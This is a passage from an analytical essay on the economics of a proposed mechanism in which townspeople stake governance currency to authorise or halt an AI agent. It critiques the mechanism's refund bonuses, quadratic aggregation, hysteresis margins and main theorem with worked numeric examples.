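In PPRN the claim has no clear meaning, because everyone waits for the deadline, as under Zubrickas's bonus, and neither side is faster.

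In PPSN people contribute when they arrive, and the claim can be false. Suppose both targets are 15 and b is again 10. Three supporters value the period at 24 in all, and three objectors would lose 21. These numbers meet every condition of the 2019 theorem. Its equilibrium strategies put a ceiling on each contribution, because nobody gives so much that her refund would be worth more to her than getting her way. Let the supporters arrive first:

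| Contributor, in order of arrival | Valuation | Most they will contribute | Most their side can have raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 10 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Bram | 8 | 4.8 | 11.0 |
| Cleo | 6 | 3.4 | 14.4 |
| Cold-store owner | −9 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Baker | −7 | 5.4 | 10.9 |
| Laundry owner | −5 | 4.3 | 15.2 |

The supporters cannot reach 15, but the objectors can, so the smaller side wins. If the objectors had come first, they would have fallen short and the supporters could have won. If every valuation were doubled, either side could reach its target before the other arrived. The result depends on when each side arrives, which has nothing to do with whether the agent should run.

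The supporters fall short because of the common refund. While the opposing market is empty, all three get the terms offered to first contributors, which makes losing attractive. Damle and colleagues derived their condition from the number of securities each market would issue on its own. Contributors receive at least that many and often more, so the condition is too weak to guarantee that a side can reach its target.

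### Who pays in the 2026 model

Chandra and colleagues keep the two markets but drop the race between them. At the deadline, the gate compares the support on the two sides. They also settle accounts differently:

| Model and side | Agent runs | Agent halted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, supporters | Pay | Get a refund and a bonus |
| 2019, objectors | Get a refund and a bonus | Pay |
| 2026, supporters | Pay | Get a refund and a bonus |
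| 2026, objectors | Pay | Get a refund and a bonus |

Nothing has changed for supporters. Objectors no longer pay for a halt, which seems fairer to a business that only wants to be left alone, but they now pay when they lose. In the original dispute, where the gate authorises the agent, the cold-store owner loses 36 in spoiled stock and the 36 she staked. The operator spends her stake on compute and oversight for the agent she tried to stop. She would have been better off staking nothing, unless a finding of harm later brought her compensation from the deployer's bond. This charge also makes it hard to justify the model's main theorem, which has objectors stake as much as they are willing to, even when they will lose.

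The new rule removes the incentive to back the side expected to lose. Once the outcome is known, two people with the same valuation, stake and bonus end up with the same amount whichever side they chose, apart from any compensation for harm, so choosing a side matters only because it can influence the decision.

Proposition 5.2 builds on this. If a person stakes c and her bonus after a halt would be b, she gets θ − c when the agent runs and b when it doesn't. The difference is

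Δ = θ − c − b

She wants the agent to run if Δ is positive and halted if it is negative. Adding money to one side can never switch the outcome to the other, so she does at least as well by putting her whole stake on the side she wants to win as by splitting it or backing the other side. This result, called sided incentive compatibility, concerns which side she picks and doesn't show that her stake reflects how much she cares.

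For an objector θ is negative, so Δ is negative whatever she stakes. Chandra and colleagues conclude that objectors contribute only against the agent, unconditionally. A supporter contributes only in favour if

c + b ≤ θ

which they call the bounded-stake condition. Her stake and bonus together must not exceed what the period is worth to her.

The proof has a gap because it treats the bonus as fixed once a person has chosen how much to stake and when. In the 2026 model, each side has its own securities market, so the bonus also depends on which side the person backs. Suppose others have already staked 10 against the agent, nobody has staked in favour of it, and a halt looks certain. The baker arrives with 5. If bonuses equal the profit on the securities, as in the earlier examples, he gets 0.8 by staking against the agent and 3.3 by staking in favour of it. He does better by backing the agent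 even though he opposes it, so the result for objectors doesn't always hold.

Damle and colleagues designed the common refund to prevent this. Restoring it would repair the proof, but would also bring back the larger payouts and the weaker reward for contributing early.

### Supporters who gain from a halt

The bounded-stake condition matters most for people who like the agent only a little. Emil lives on a street that the gritting lorries would have reached anyway, so the agent saves him only 2 a period. If he is the first to stake 5 against it, his bonus after a halt is 3.3, which is more than the 2 he would gain if the agent ran and he had paid nothing.

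The stake is a gamble, since he ends up 3 worse off if the agent runs. If his 5 doesn't influence the decision, staking it is better than staking nothing when the chance of a halt is above 60%. The threshold is the same for everyone with that stake and bonus, whatever they think of the agent, because it depends only on the 5 they risk and the 3.3 they could win.

Residents with no interest in the agent face a similar temptation. Someone who values the period at zero gains nothing from authorisation and loses any stake she makes if the agent runs, so if she takes part at all, she will want a halt. The bonus can therefore draw indifferent and mildly favourable residents into the market against the agent, where the operator cannot tell them from people the agent harms.

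The bias towards halting comes from the size of the bonus and would be just as strong for a harmless agent as for a dangerous one. A town might still accept some bias as a precaution.

The conditions on the securities market don't seem to rule out such reversals, although Chandra and colleagues say they do, citing in particular the limit on the sponsor's loss. In the logarithmic example, the sponsor can lose at most 6.9 in each market, and Emil's 3.3 is well within that limit. The liquidity condition doesn't help either, since it guarantees that every stake earns some profit after a halt. The bounded-stake condition is therefore a separate assumption about people's valuations. The operator cannot check it, because valuations are private.

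A smaller bonus would make reversals rarer. With b = 1 instead of 10, Emil's profit on a stake of 5 would be about 0.7, and he would prefer the agent to run if he could avoid staking anything. But a smaller bonus would weaken the incentive to commit early. Damle and colleagues give similar advice for their own scheme. If the budget is too large, people contribute just enough to get a good refund, and if it is too small, they have little reason to contribute.

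### Paying for refusals

In the theory of one-sided crowdfunding, nobody collects the bonus on a worthwhile project. Adding a market for objectors changes this. Under the 2019 rules, one side always loses, so the sponsor owes a bonus whenever anyone on that side has contributed. Under the 2026 rules, bonuses are due on both sides after every halt.

With b = 10, each market can cost the sponsor up to 6.9 per period. If a town refused the agent every month for a year and both sides contributed heavily, it could owe up to 166 across the two markets. Asha, Bram and Cleo together would gain only 9 from an authorised period. The limited budget that Chandra and colleagues set aside is for a different payment, which rewards people for reporting their beliefs honestly.

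Lattimer and Zubrickas (2023), in *Refund bonuses and revenue equivalence*, observe that earlier research left open who should pay. They study a project that goes ahead if enough people pay a fixed contribution, when nobody knows exactly how much others value it. The project can then fail even in equilibrium, and the entrepreneur behind it sometimes has to pay the bonus. They prove that the entrepreneur can recover the expected cost by asking for a larger contribution. If people would have paid c without a bonus, adding a bonus b raises the contribution to

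c + b(1 − p) / p

where p is the chance of success for someone who contributes. The same people still contribute, and the entrepreneur's expected revenue stays the same.

This works well when failure is rare. With a contribution of 5, a bonus of 2 and an 80% chance of success, the new contribution is 5.5. At 40%, the success rate Lattimer and Zubrickas cite for the crowdfunding platform Kickstarter, it would be 8. If the agent had only a 10% chance of being allowed to run, the new contribution would be 23.

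Higher contributions also make mild supporters prefer a halt again. Bram values a period at 8. If he has to stake 8, he gains nothing when the agent runs and 2 when it is halted, so he prefers a halt. The more often a town refuses an agent, the more money each authorised period has to raise to cover the bonuses, and the more supporters turn against authorisation. Lattimer and Zubrickas also assume that the project harms nobody. In the 2026 model, objectors pay whenever the agent runs, so part of any such surcharge would come from them.

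The deployer could pay the bonus instead. That would give it a reason to withdraw an agent that residents are likely to refuse, since every failed attempt would cost it money. But residents could then refuse a moderately useful agent month after month and collect the bonus each time. Emil would make 3.3 from each refusal, compared with 2 from letting the agent run. Zubrickas's limit, which keeps the bonus below the group's joint gain from going ahead, offers no protection when the agent does more harm than good, because the joint gain is then negative and any bonus exceeds it.

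If the town paid the bonuses from general taxation, money would move from residents who stayed out of the market to those who staked. The operator could instead issue new governance currency to cover the bonuses. This would need no tax money, but people who staked early in refused periods would accumulate currency and carry more weight in later decisions. Chandra and colleagues don't model how each person's holding changes from one period to the next.

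## Turning contributions into a yes or no

When the window closes, the operator has to combine five stakes of 4 in favour of the agent and one of 36 against it into a single answer. Chandra and colleagues do this with a formula that economists designed for dividing money among public projects.

### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed quadratic funding as a way to pay for free software, local news and other goods that many people share. People contribute what they like to a project, and the project receives

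F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual contributions. If five residents each give 4 to a park, the square roots add up to 10 and the park receives 100. The residents have paid 20, and a matching pool, which taxes or a donor must fill, pays the other 80. If one resident gives 20 and nobody else gives anything, the park receives 20 and the pool pays nothing.

The match is meant to correct for free-riding. With ordinary donations, an extra unit from one resident buys one extra unit of park. She stops giving once that unit is worth less than 1 to her, even if her four neighbours would each value it just as much. Under quadratic funding, an extra unit from her raises the park's funding at a rate of 5 to 1 (the sum of the square roots divided by her own, 10 / 2), so she keeps giving until another unit of park is worth only one-fifth to her. If all five do this, the last unit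 is worth 5 × 1/5 = 1 to the group, which is what it costs. The result also holds when people give different amounts, because each person's value for the last unit equals her share of the sum of square roots, and the shares add up to 1.

The proof assumes that people are selfish, that benefits grow smoothly but ever more slowly as funding rises, that the organiser can tell contributors apart, and that nobody takes the cost of filling the pool into account. Buterin and colleagues also assume that society has already distributed basic resources fairly, so they don't try to correct for some people having more to give.

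In practice the pool is limited. For a sponsor with a fixed budget, Buterin and colleagues suggest a mixture of quadratic funding and ordinary donations:

F = α(√c₁ + … + √cₙ)² + (1 − α)(c₁ + … + cₙ)

With α = 0.1, the park would receive 28 instead of 100. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) studies Gitcoin, a platform that has used the formula to support open-source software. Gitcoin's matching funds ran out early in the funding rounds, partly because contributors spread small amounts over many projects.

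Gitcoin's experience also casts doubt on what the number of contributors measures. For *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) interviewed eight volunteers who ran funding rounds there. Six complained that the formula favoured the most popular projects, and some said that donors mostly chose names they already knew. The sample is small, but the complaint matters for any scheme that rewards breadth of support, because good publicity can attract contributors just as good work can. Miller and colleagues also prove that quadratic funding overfunds a project when people give partly for one another's benefit.

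### The formula without the money

Chandra and colleagues apply the formula to each side separately and call the result that side's effective support. For the town it comes to:

- in favour: S⁺ = (√4 + √4 + √4 + √4 + √4)² = 10² = 100
- against: S⁻ = (√36)² = 36

The 100 is only a score. No pool tops up the supporters' stakes, and the escrow holds a total of 56 units from both sides. The 2026 model allows a patron to subsidise the agent, but the subsidy goes into compute and doesn't affect the yes or no. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), a design for communities that develop their own software, describes quadratic funding as useful for sharing a common budget among several projects, but the town has one agent and no such budget.

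Without the pool, the argument for efficiency no longer applies. If one of the five park donors keeps her 4, the park's funding falls from 100 to 64, so her contribution adds 36. Suppose instead that the side with the larger effective support decides about the agent. If one supporter keeps her 4, the other four still have 64 against the opponents' 36, and the agent runs as before. Her stake matters only if it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the answer.

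Buterin and colleagues' proof assumes that each extra unit of funding buys a little more of the good. For projects that are worth little until they reach a certain size, they suggest adding a threshold with refunds and, if needed, a bonus for contributors. Chandra and colleagues' model already includes these refunds and bonuses, so its square roots need a different justification. They use square roots because the formula favours many contributors over a few.

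The two designs also treat opposition differently. Buterin and colleagues let people contribute against a project and subtract the opponents' square roots from the supporters' before squaring, which would give (10 − 6)² = 16. Under this rule, the gains and losses from the last unit of funding still add up to its cost. Chandra and colleagues square each side before subtracting, which gives 10² − 6² = 64, but they offer no similar derivation for that order.

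### How much wealth still counts

Chandra and colleagues' rule does not fully filter out wealth, though they write that it does because the decision depends on effective supports and never on raw totals. A lone contributor's effective support equals her stake, so the cold-store owner can double hers by doubling her money. If she stakes more than 100, she outweighs the five supporters, who staked 20 in total.

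When a side has several contributors, each stake counts by its square root. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) notes that under square-root voting, someone with 100 times a neighbour's balance has 10 times the voting power. Five residents who stake 400 each therefore have the same effective support as fifty who stake 4 each. Chandra and colleagues accept in their discussion of limitations that the formula corrects for wealth only in part.

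The discount also applies to severe harm. A stake of 36 could come from a rich resident with a mild objection or from a business about to lose 36 in stock, and the formula gives both the same weight. The cold-store owner loses nine times as much as each supporter gains, but the square root of her stake is only three times that of each supporter's. If the stakes match what people stand to gain or lose, the agent does 16 more harm than good each period but still wins by 100 to 36.

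The influence of wealth also depends on how the town distributes the governance currency, which the 2026 model leaves open. Suppose the town gave every resident 20 units per period and banned trading them. Nobody could then outspend a neighbour, but the cold-store owner could no longer stake 36, however much stock she stood to lose.

### The gate

The gate authorises the agent for a period only if all of these conditions hold:

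- The agent is within the limits that outside evaluators have certified as safe.
- The effective support in its favour, S⁺, is at least H⁰, the minimum support.
- Its net support, S⁺ − S⁻, reaches the required margin. This is the start margin, κ_start, if the agent was not running in the previous period, and the halt margin, κ_halt, if it was.

The halt margin cannot be higher than the start margin, and neither can be negative.

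Chandra and colleagues call the minimum support a quorum and intend it to stop a small group from capturing the decision. Quorums are familiar from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members usually vote with blockchain tokens. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes a common rule under which a proposal needs both a quorum and a majority. If the quorum counts votes on both sides, opponents can help a proposal pass by voting against it. The gate avoids this problem by counting only support towards the minimum.

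However, one resident can meet the minimum alone. If H⁰ is 60, ten residents can reach it by staking 0.6 each, or 6 in all, but a single resident can also reach it by staking 60. To rule out capture by one rich supporter, a town would also need to require a minimum number of contributors.

Now suppose the start margin is 50, the halt margin is 20, and the five supporters stake 4 each every month. The cold-store owner stakes more as the weather gets hotter and she loses more stock to power cuts.

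| Month | In favour | Against | Net support | Running the month before? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 100 | 36 | 64 | No | Starts |
| June | 100 | 60 | 40 | Yes | Keeps running |
| July | 100 | 85 | 15 | Yes | Halts |
| August | 100 | 60 | 40 | No | Stays halted |

The stakes are the same in June and August, but the decisions differ. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. A thermostat, for instance, might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21, so that the boiler doesn't switch on and off every few minutes. *A Participatory Democratic Budgeting Algorithm* (2017) proposes a similar rule for public spending, breaking ties in favour of the previous year's budget, which may limit how quickly budgets change.

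### Whether the gate leans towards safety

Chandra and colleagues describe the two margins as tilted towards safety, because an agent needs a comfortable lead to start and stops as soon as its net support falls below the halt margin. The higher start margin does add caution compared with a single margin of 20, under which the agent would have restarted in August. But the lower halt margin protects an agent that is already running, which would have stopped in June under a single margin of 50.

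The protection can be expensive for objectors. If five supporters stake 4 each, the cold-store owner can prevent the agent from starting by staking more than 50, but she needs more than 80 to stop it once it is running. If she stakes her whole loss each month, a running agent can cost her up to 80 while the five supporters gain 20 in total.

Making it easier to halt an agent than to refuse to start it would not work well. With a start margin of 20 and a halt margin of 50, an agent with steady net support of 40 would start one month, halt the next, and start again the month after. A town that wanted more caution could raise both margins, or use a single high margin and accept more switching.

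Other parts of the gate do favour caution. Supporters must renew their support every period, and if nobody contributes, the agent stops. With a positive halt margin, it also stops even if supporters slightly outweigh objectors, as in July. But in Chandra and colleagues' design, the deployer commits to the margins and the minimum before contributions open. Unless a regulator or the town chooses the numbers, a deployer could make its agent harder to stop by setting the halt margin at zero.

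The margins also affect free-riding. To start, the agent needs a net support of 50 after the owner's 36 is subtracted. All five supporters are pivotal at this stage because the agent can't start if any of them withdraws, although each could cut her stake from 4 to just over 1.6 if the others kept theirs. Once the agent is running, it needs only 20, and any one supporter can withdraw completely because the other four still give it a net support of 64 − 36 = 28. If two withdraw, each expecting the other to stay, the agent stops. A lower halt margin therefore weakens each supporter's reason to keep contributing, and net support may fall even though nobody has changed her mind about the agent.

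### Fixed margins in a growing electorate

Quadratic funding works the same way in any currency because doubling every contribution doubles the funding, but doubling every stake can change the outcome of a gate with fixed margins. In August, stakes of 4 from each supporter and 60 from the owner gave a net support of 40. If everyone had twice as much governance currency and staked twice as much, the net support would be 80 and the agent would start. An operator that issued new currency to pay refund bonuses could therefore effectively lower both margins without announcing a change.

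Turnout matters even more. If everybody stakes 1, a side's effective support is the square of the number of people on it. A vote of 5 to 1 then gives a net support of 25 − 1 = 24, which is too little to start the agent, while a vote of 26 to 25 gives 676 − 625 = 51, which is enough. A start margin that is hard for six residents to reach would be met by almost any majority among a few hundred.

In *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026) work out how large a lead a group should require when votes arrive gradually. In their model, a planner wants to follow the majority of a fixed electorate, prefers to decide sooner, and faces a deadline. The planner should stop counting once the lead reaches a threshold that depends on turnout and the time left. At a given date, this threshold first rises with turnout, then falls as fewer voters remain who could overturn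 the lead. At the deadline it falls to zero, because no more votes can arrive.

The gate applies only at the deadline, so the possibility that late voters will change the result does not justify its margins. A town would need a different reason, perhaps that wrongly starting an agent is worse than wrongly refusing it. Bhatt and colleagues treat the two mistakes as equally bad and give every voter equal weight, so the town cannot use their model to find the right margins for that case. It could at least avoid the problems with currency and turnout by requiring net support to reach a certain share of the two sides' combined effective support.

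Their work also suggests that a town needn't always wait for the deadline. They tested a version of their rule on past referendums at Polkadot, a blockchain network, allowing a 2% risk of error. It decided the median referendum on day 11 of 28, about 15 days sooner than the existing procedure, and reached a different result in fewer than 2% of cases. A town might value a faster decision when an agent is doing harm, although closing early would also give residents less time to watch it.

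### The same stakes under other rules

The gate is one of several rules for combining the six residents' views. The table compares the two sides under each rule. It leaves out quorums and includes a margin only for the gate.

| Rule | In favour | Against | Agent | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 5 | 1 | Runs | Number of people |
| Linear sum | 20 | 36 | Halted | Total amount staked |
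| Quadratic voting, with the stakes as payments | 10 | 6 | Runs | Number of people, and payments at a discount |
| Quadratic voting, with votes in proportion to valuations | 2.0 | 3.6 | Halted | Total value |
| Conviction voting, with stakes held equally long | 19.0 | 34.2 | Halted | Amount held |
| Conviction voting, with a new objector | 19.0 | 14.2 | Runs | Amount held and persistence |
| The gate, starting from a halt | 100 | 36 | Runs | Number of people, and stakes at a discount |

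One person, one vote is the hardest rule for wealth to influence, but it ignores how much each person has at stake. Buterin and colleagues explain that a majority vote follows the median person, while the total benefit depends on the mean. In this example, the median person gains 4, but the mean is a loss of about 2.7.

The linear sum resembles the usual practice in DAOs, where voting power is proportional to tokens. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists capture by wealthy holders among the risks of this practice. But if people stake what an outcome is worth to them, the linear sum picks the outcome with the greater total value, which in this example is halting the agent.

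Quadratic voting and the gate both use square roots, but the resemblance is misleading. In quadratic voting, the price is the square of the number of votes, so payments of 4 and 36 buy 2 and 6 votes. The supporters then win by 10 votes to 6. Squaring those totals gives 100 and 36, which doesn't change which side is ahead, so without margins the two rules always pick the same side from the same payments.

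But people would probably not make the same payments. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014), a voter buys votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to her. Each additional vote costs more than the last, so if all voters see the same chance of changing the result, they buy votes in proportion to their valuations. Suppose residents buy a tenth of a vote for each unit the result is worth to them. The supporters buy 0.4 votes each, or 2.0 in all, and the owner buys 3.6 and wins. She cares nine times as much as a supporter, so she buys nine times as many votes and pays 81 times as much. In the gate's worked example, she stakes only nine times as much and gets three times the weight. Which pattern people would follow depends on their incentives, and the equilibrium theorem in the 2026 model assumes that they are willing to stake close to their full valuations.

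Lalley and Weyl show that voters don't all have the same chance of changing the result. If opinion leans one way, a person with an extreme view on the losing side may buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. As the electorate grows, such a person becomes less likely to exist, and the expected loss of value tends to zero. That is reassuring for a large town but offers little assurance for six people. Voters also need a reason to keep what they don't spend. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) notes that the original proposal used real money. Residents who could spend their units only on governing one agent would have little reason to save any.

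Conviction voting adds time. According to Gitcoin's *Conviction Voting*, the Commons Stack and 1Hive, two blockchain communities, pioneered it in 2019. Members place tokens behind proposals for spending a shared fund, and the weight of those tokens grows the longer they stay there. A proposal passes when its accumulated weight reaches a threshold. *Hybrid-DAOs* (2024) gives the weight as

tokens × (1 − e^(−kt))

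where t is how long a member has supported the proposal and k sets how quickly the weight builds up. Since members support proposals and don't vote against them, the town would have to list halting the agent as a rival proposal.

The table assumes that k = 0.5 and that supporters have held their stakes for six periods. If the owner has objected for just as long, she wins. If the harm is new and she has objected for one period, her 36 tokens have a weight of 14.2, so the agent keeps running. By the next period her weight is 22.8 and the agent stops.

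Emmett (2022), in *Conviction Voting*, regards this slowness as a strength because nobody can swing a decision at the last minute by moving a large number of tokens. That seems reasonable for decisions about a shared fund, but overseers of an agent may need to react to something that happened last week. If Dana, the owner of the delivery firm, supported the agent for months and then saw it handle a frost badly, she would have to give up her accumulated weight and start from nothing on the other side. *Hybrid-DAOs* warns that this can make people reluctant to switch even after they have changed their minds. Under the gate, Dana's new stake counts in full at the next deadline, although the lower halt margin still gives the running agent an advantage.

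## Does authorisation follow broad support? The theorem and its assumptions

The gate compares stakes, but a town wants the decision to reflect what the agent is worth to its residents. Theorem 5.7, the main theorem of the 2026 model, connects the two by showing that, under a list of assumptions, the gate makes the same decision it would if everyone staked as much as they were willing to.

Chandra and colleagues call that amount a person's capacity, w. It is the size of her valuation minus the bonus she would get after a halt, or |θ| − b. They combine each side's capacities with the same formula the gate applies to stakes:

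- Φ⁺ = (the sum of √w over all supporters)²
- Φ⁻ = (the sum of √w over all objectors)²

By the theorem, an agent that was not running in the previous period starts exactly when

Φ⁺ ≥ H⁰ and Φ⁺ − Φ⁻ ≥ κ_start

where H⁰ is the minimum support and κ_start the start margin. For an agent that is already running, the halt margin takes the place of the start margin. The theorem predicts only the decision, since many different combinations of stakes can produce the same yes.

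If bonuses are negligible, capacities in the town's original dispute equal the stakes of 4 and 36. So the supporters still lead by 100 to 36, and the agent should start.

### Effective breadth

Write ϑ for the sum of one side's capacities. Chandra and colleagues define that side's effective breadth as n = Φ / ϑ. It measures how many people are really behind a side, and it always lies between 1 and the number of contributors, m. Two lines are enough to prove this:

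- Multiplying out the square gives Φ = ϑ + the sum of 2√(wᵢwⱼ) over all pairs of people, so Φ is at least ϑ.
- Each 2√(wᵢwⱼ) is at most wᵢ + wⱼ, and each person belongs to m − 1 pairs, so Φ is at most ϑ + (m − 1)ϑ = mϑ.

Five supporters with 4 each have an effective breadth of 5, the maximum. If one of them had 16 and the other four had 1 each, the total would still be 20, but the effective breadth would fall to 3.2. The cold-store owner, alone on her side, has an effective breadth of 1.

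Since Φ = nϑ, a side with the smaller total can still win. According to Proposition 5.8, Φ⁺ is larger than Φ⁻ whenever

n⁺ / n⁻ > ϑ⁻ / ϑ⁺

In the town, the supporters' side is 5 times as broad, while the objector's total is only 1.8 times as large, so breadth prevails.

The result depends heavily on how the harm is distributed. If the loss of 36 fell on nine shops at 4 each, Φ⁻ would be 324 and the agent would not start. Small losses spread across many people can also block a useful agent. If one resident gained 90 and ten others lost 1 each, the objectors would lead by 100 to 90, although total gains would exceed total losses by 80.

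Harm concentrated on one person counts for less as the number of supporters grows. When m supporters gain equally, a lone objector has to lose more than m times their total gain to outweigh them. For the five supporters, that threshold is 100. If a hundred residents gained 4 each, for a total of 400, it would be 40,000. Chandra and colleagues call the equilibria in their theorem efficient, meaning that no coalition could upset them, not that the decision produces the greatest total value.

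### What the proof assumes

The theorem takes valuations as given, including any that the agent has influenced. It also relies on these assumptions:

| Assumption | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Separable belief rewards (A1): payments for honest forecasts don't depend on anyone's stake, side or timing | Lets the proof ignore those payments | Assumed, as in the 2019 model |
| Attested compensation (A2): only objectors with a confirmed finding of harm receive compensation, and its size depends on the harm and not on the stake | Stops supporters from staking against the agent to claim money | A rule of the scheme, plus an assumption about accurate findings |
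| Stakes limited by valuation (A3): people are willing to stake up to their capacity and no more | Supplies the amounts that the theorem compares | Inherited from the crowdfunding models |
| Bounded stakes: a supporter's stake and bonus together don't exceed her valuation | Stops supporters from preferring a halt | Assumed |
| Commonly known valuations | Lets each side work out what the other can stake | Assumed, as in Bagnoli and Lipman's model |
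| An equilibrium that no coalition would upset | Sets aside bad equilibria, such as one where nobody stakes anything | Adapted from the crowdfunding models |

Chandra and colleagues prove three supporting results themselves: adding money to a side never hurts that side, people contribute only to the side they want to win, and they contribute as soon as they arrive. The last two hold only under the restrictions described earlier. The proof also assumes that the agent is within its certified safety limits and that the margin is high enough to release the compute the agent needs.

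The assumption about compensation is stronger than it looks, because it implies that nobody who gains from the agent overall will have a confirmed claim for harm. Bram's valuation of 8 might consist of a gain of 10 from gritted roads and a loss of 2 from power cuts. If auditors recognised the loss, he could claim for it only by staking something against the agent. Taking square roots gives such small stakes disproportionate weight. If a hundred residents in his position each staked 0.01 alongside the cold-store owner's 36, they would add only 1 unit of currency but raise the effective support for a halt from 36 to 256.

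Bonuses also affect the result, and they depend on when people arrive, so valuations alone determine whether the agent starts only when bonuses are negligible. If Asha, Bram and Cleo value a period at 10, 8 and 6, Φ⁺ is 71 without bonuses. With a bonus equal to the profit on the logarithmic securities used earlier (b = 10), Φ⁺ is 53.7 if they arrive in that order and 52.0 if they arrive in reverse. With a start margin of 53 and no objectors, whether the agent started would depend on the order of arrival.

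### One supporter against one objector

We can use Chandra and colleagues' payoffs to work through a dispute between two people, though they don't do this themselves. Suppose a supporter values the period at 100, an objector would lose 36, the start margin is 1, and there are no bonuses, compensation or minimum support. A lone contributor's effective support equals her stake, so the agent starts if the supporter stakes at least 1 more than the objector. By the theorem it should start, since the supporter's gain exceeds the objector's loss by 100 − 36 = 64.

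In the proof, the objector stakes her full 36 and the supporter stakes just enough to win, which is 37. This is an equilibrium only if neither of them could do better by changing her own stake. The supporter couldn't, but the objector's results are as follows:

| Objector's stake, if the supporter stakes 37 | Agent | Objector's payoff, 2026 settlement | Objector's payoff, 2019 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
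| 0 | Runs | −36 | −36 |
| 36 | Runs | −72 | −36 |
| 37 | Halted | 0 | −37 |

Under the 2026 settlement, a stake of 36 is the worst of the three choices. The agent runs anyway, and the operator spends her stake on it. A token stake would save her almost all of the 36 and still entitle her to compensation if auditors confirmed the harm.

The proof treats a losing objector as no worse off for having staked, citing the securities' "bounded-loss" conditions. In the crowdfunding models, however, those conditions limit the sponsor's losses. *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (Chandra, Gujar and Narahari, 2016) requires the securities to have bounded loss, yet contributors in its model get nothing back once a project reaches its target.

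Staking 37 would be better still for the objector, because the agent stops and she gets her whole stake back. The proof rules this out on the ground that 37 is more than she stands to lose. But she pays only if the agent runs, so the amount she is willing to stake on a halt is limited by how much governance currency she holds, not by her loss.

If the objector holds more than 100, she can stop the agent at no cost. Once she has staked 100, the supporter would have to stake 101 for something she values at 100. An objector who would lose only 1, rather than 36, could do the same.

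With a smaller holding, say 60, the objector can't be sure of stopping the agent. If the supporter moves first, she stakes 61, which the objector cannot match. If the objector moves first, the supporter can outbid her. The agent runs, as the theorem predicts, but only because the objector holds 60, and it would run however much she stood to lose.

A stricter definition of equilibrium doesn't rule out the large stake. Bagnoli and Lipman dealt with a similar problem, in which a person can safely promise more than a streetlight is worth to her if she expects the collection to fail and her money to come back. They excluded such promises because somebody else might accidentally give enough to complete the total, and she would then have to pay. The objector, by contrast, loses her 100 only if the supporter stakes at least 101, which would never make sense for the supporter. Once we discard such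 stakes, as Bagnoli and Lipman do, 100 is at least as good for the objector as any other stake, whatever the supporter does.

No coalition would change this outcome either. The supporter can't profitably start the agent alone, and the objector has no reason to help unless the supporter pays her, but the model doesn't include payments. The agent therefore stays off in this equilibrium, and the only assumption the example violates is the limit on stakes.

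The same thing can happen with more people. Suppose every resident of the town holds 20 units, and the agent's lorries wake three people, each of whom would pay 1 to avoid it. By the theorem, the objectors have a weight of 9 against the supporters' 100, so the agent starts. But if each objector stakes all 20 units, their effective support is (3√20)² = 180. The five supporters won't stake more than 4 each, because they pay when the agent runs. The agent stays off and the objectors get their 60 units back. The supporters miss out on a joint gain of 20, while the objectors avoid a total loss of 3.

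The other direction of the theorem holds up better. If Φ⁺ − Φ⁻ is below the margin, objectors can stop the agent by staking no more than they would lose if it ran, and they get their stakes back. So the agent cannot run in equilibrium, provided the objectors hold enough currency. Under the 2026 rules, an agent therefore needs a lead in weighted support at least as large as the margin to run, but that lead doesn't guarantee that it will.

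### Why the 2019 settlement fits the proof

The limit on objectors' stakes makes sense under the older rules. In Damle and colleagues' 2019 scheme, an objector who stakes z ends up with −z after a halt and with θ + b if the agent runs. She therefore prefers a halt only if

z + b ≤ |θ|

Her limit is therefore |θ| − b, the same as the capacity in the 2026 theorem. Under the 2026 settlement, however, she prefers a halt whatever she has staked, and a larger bonus strengthens that preference.

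The last column of the table shows how the 2019 settlement would fix the two-person example. If the objector stakes 36 and loses, she is no worse off than if she had staked nothing. She would lose 37 by stopping the agent but only 36 by letting it run. The stakes in the proof are then an equilibrium, and the agent starts as predicted.

Returning to the older settlement would also bring back its drawbacks, which are the charge for a successful halt and the temptation to back the side likely to lose. A rule that charged objectors whatever the outcome would charge them even when they stopped the agent, but it wouldn't give a losing objector any reason to stake 36.

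### When valuations are private

The mechanism is meant for a town that doesn't know what its residents have at stake, but the theorem assumes that the residents know this about one another. If they don't, the agent may stay off even when the theorem's condition holds.

Suppose the 2019 settlement applies and the objector stakes her whole loss, which the supporter thinks is equally likely to be 10 or 60. If the supporter stakes 61, the agent is certain to run and she is left with 100 − 61 = 39. If she stakes 11, she is left with 89 when the loss is 10 and nothing when it is 60, an average of 44.5. She does better to stake 11, so the agent stays off half the time, although her valuation of 100 is high enough in both cases. She could instead wait to see the objector's stake, but in the proof everyone contributes on arrival.

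Bagnoli and Lipman likewise warned about their streetlight example that people who are unsure of one another's valuations may contribute too little, because each weighs the cost of giving more against a better chance of success. They added that a small amount of uncertainty does little harm, because each of their efficient equilibria is close to an equilibrium of a game with slightly uncertain valuations. That argument needs an equilibrium to start from, and the 2026 proof doesn't establish one under its own settlement.

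Research on related mechanisms has reached different conclusions about efficiency. Freitas and Maldonado (2022), in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, found that quadratic funding with private valuations is efficient only under very special conditions, and that the inefficiency grows with the population. Lalley and Weyl, who also assumed private valuations, found that the inefficiency of quadratic voting disappears as the electorate grows. Neither result applies directly to the gate, because it uses the quadratic funding formula for a yes-or-no decision and settles stakes differently from both mechanisms.

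Chandra and colleagues suggest that the same behaviour would be an equilibrium with private valuations if people learned enough from the securities market, but they don't develop the argument. The market seems poorly suited to this because its price can only rise, even when someone learns that a halt has become less likely.

### When one decision affects the next

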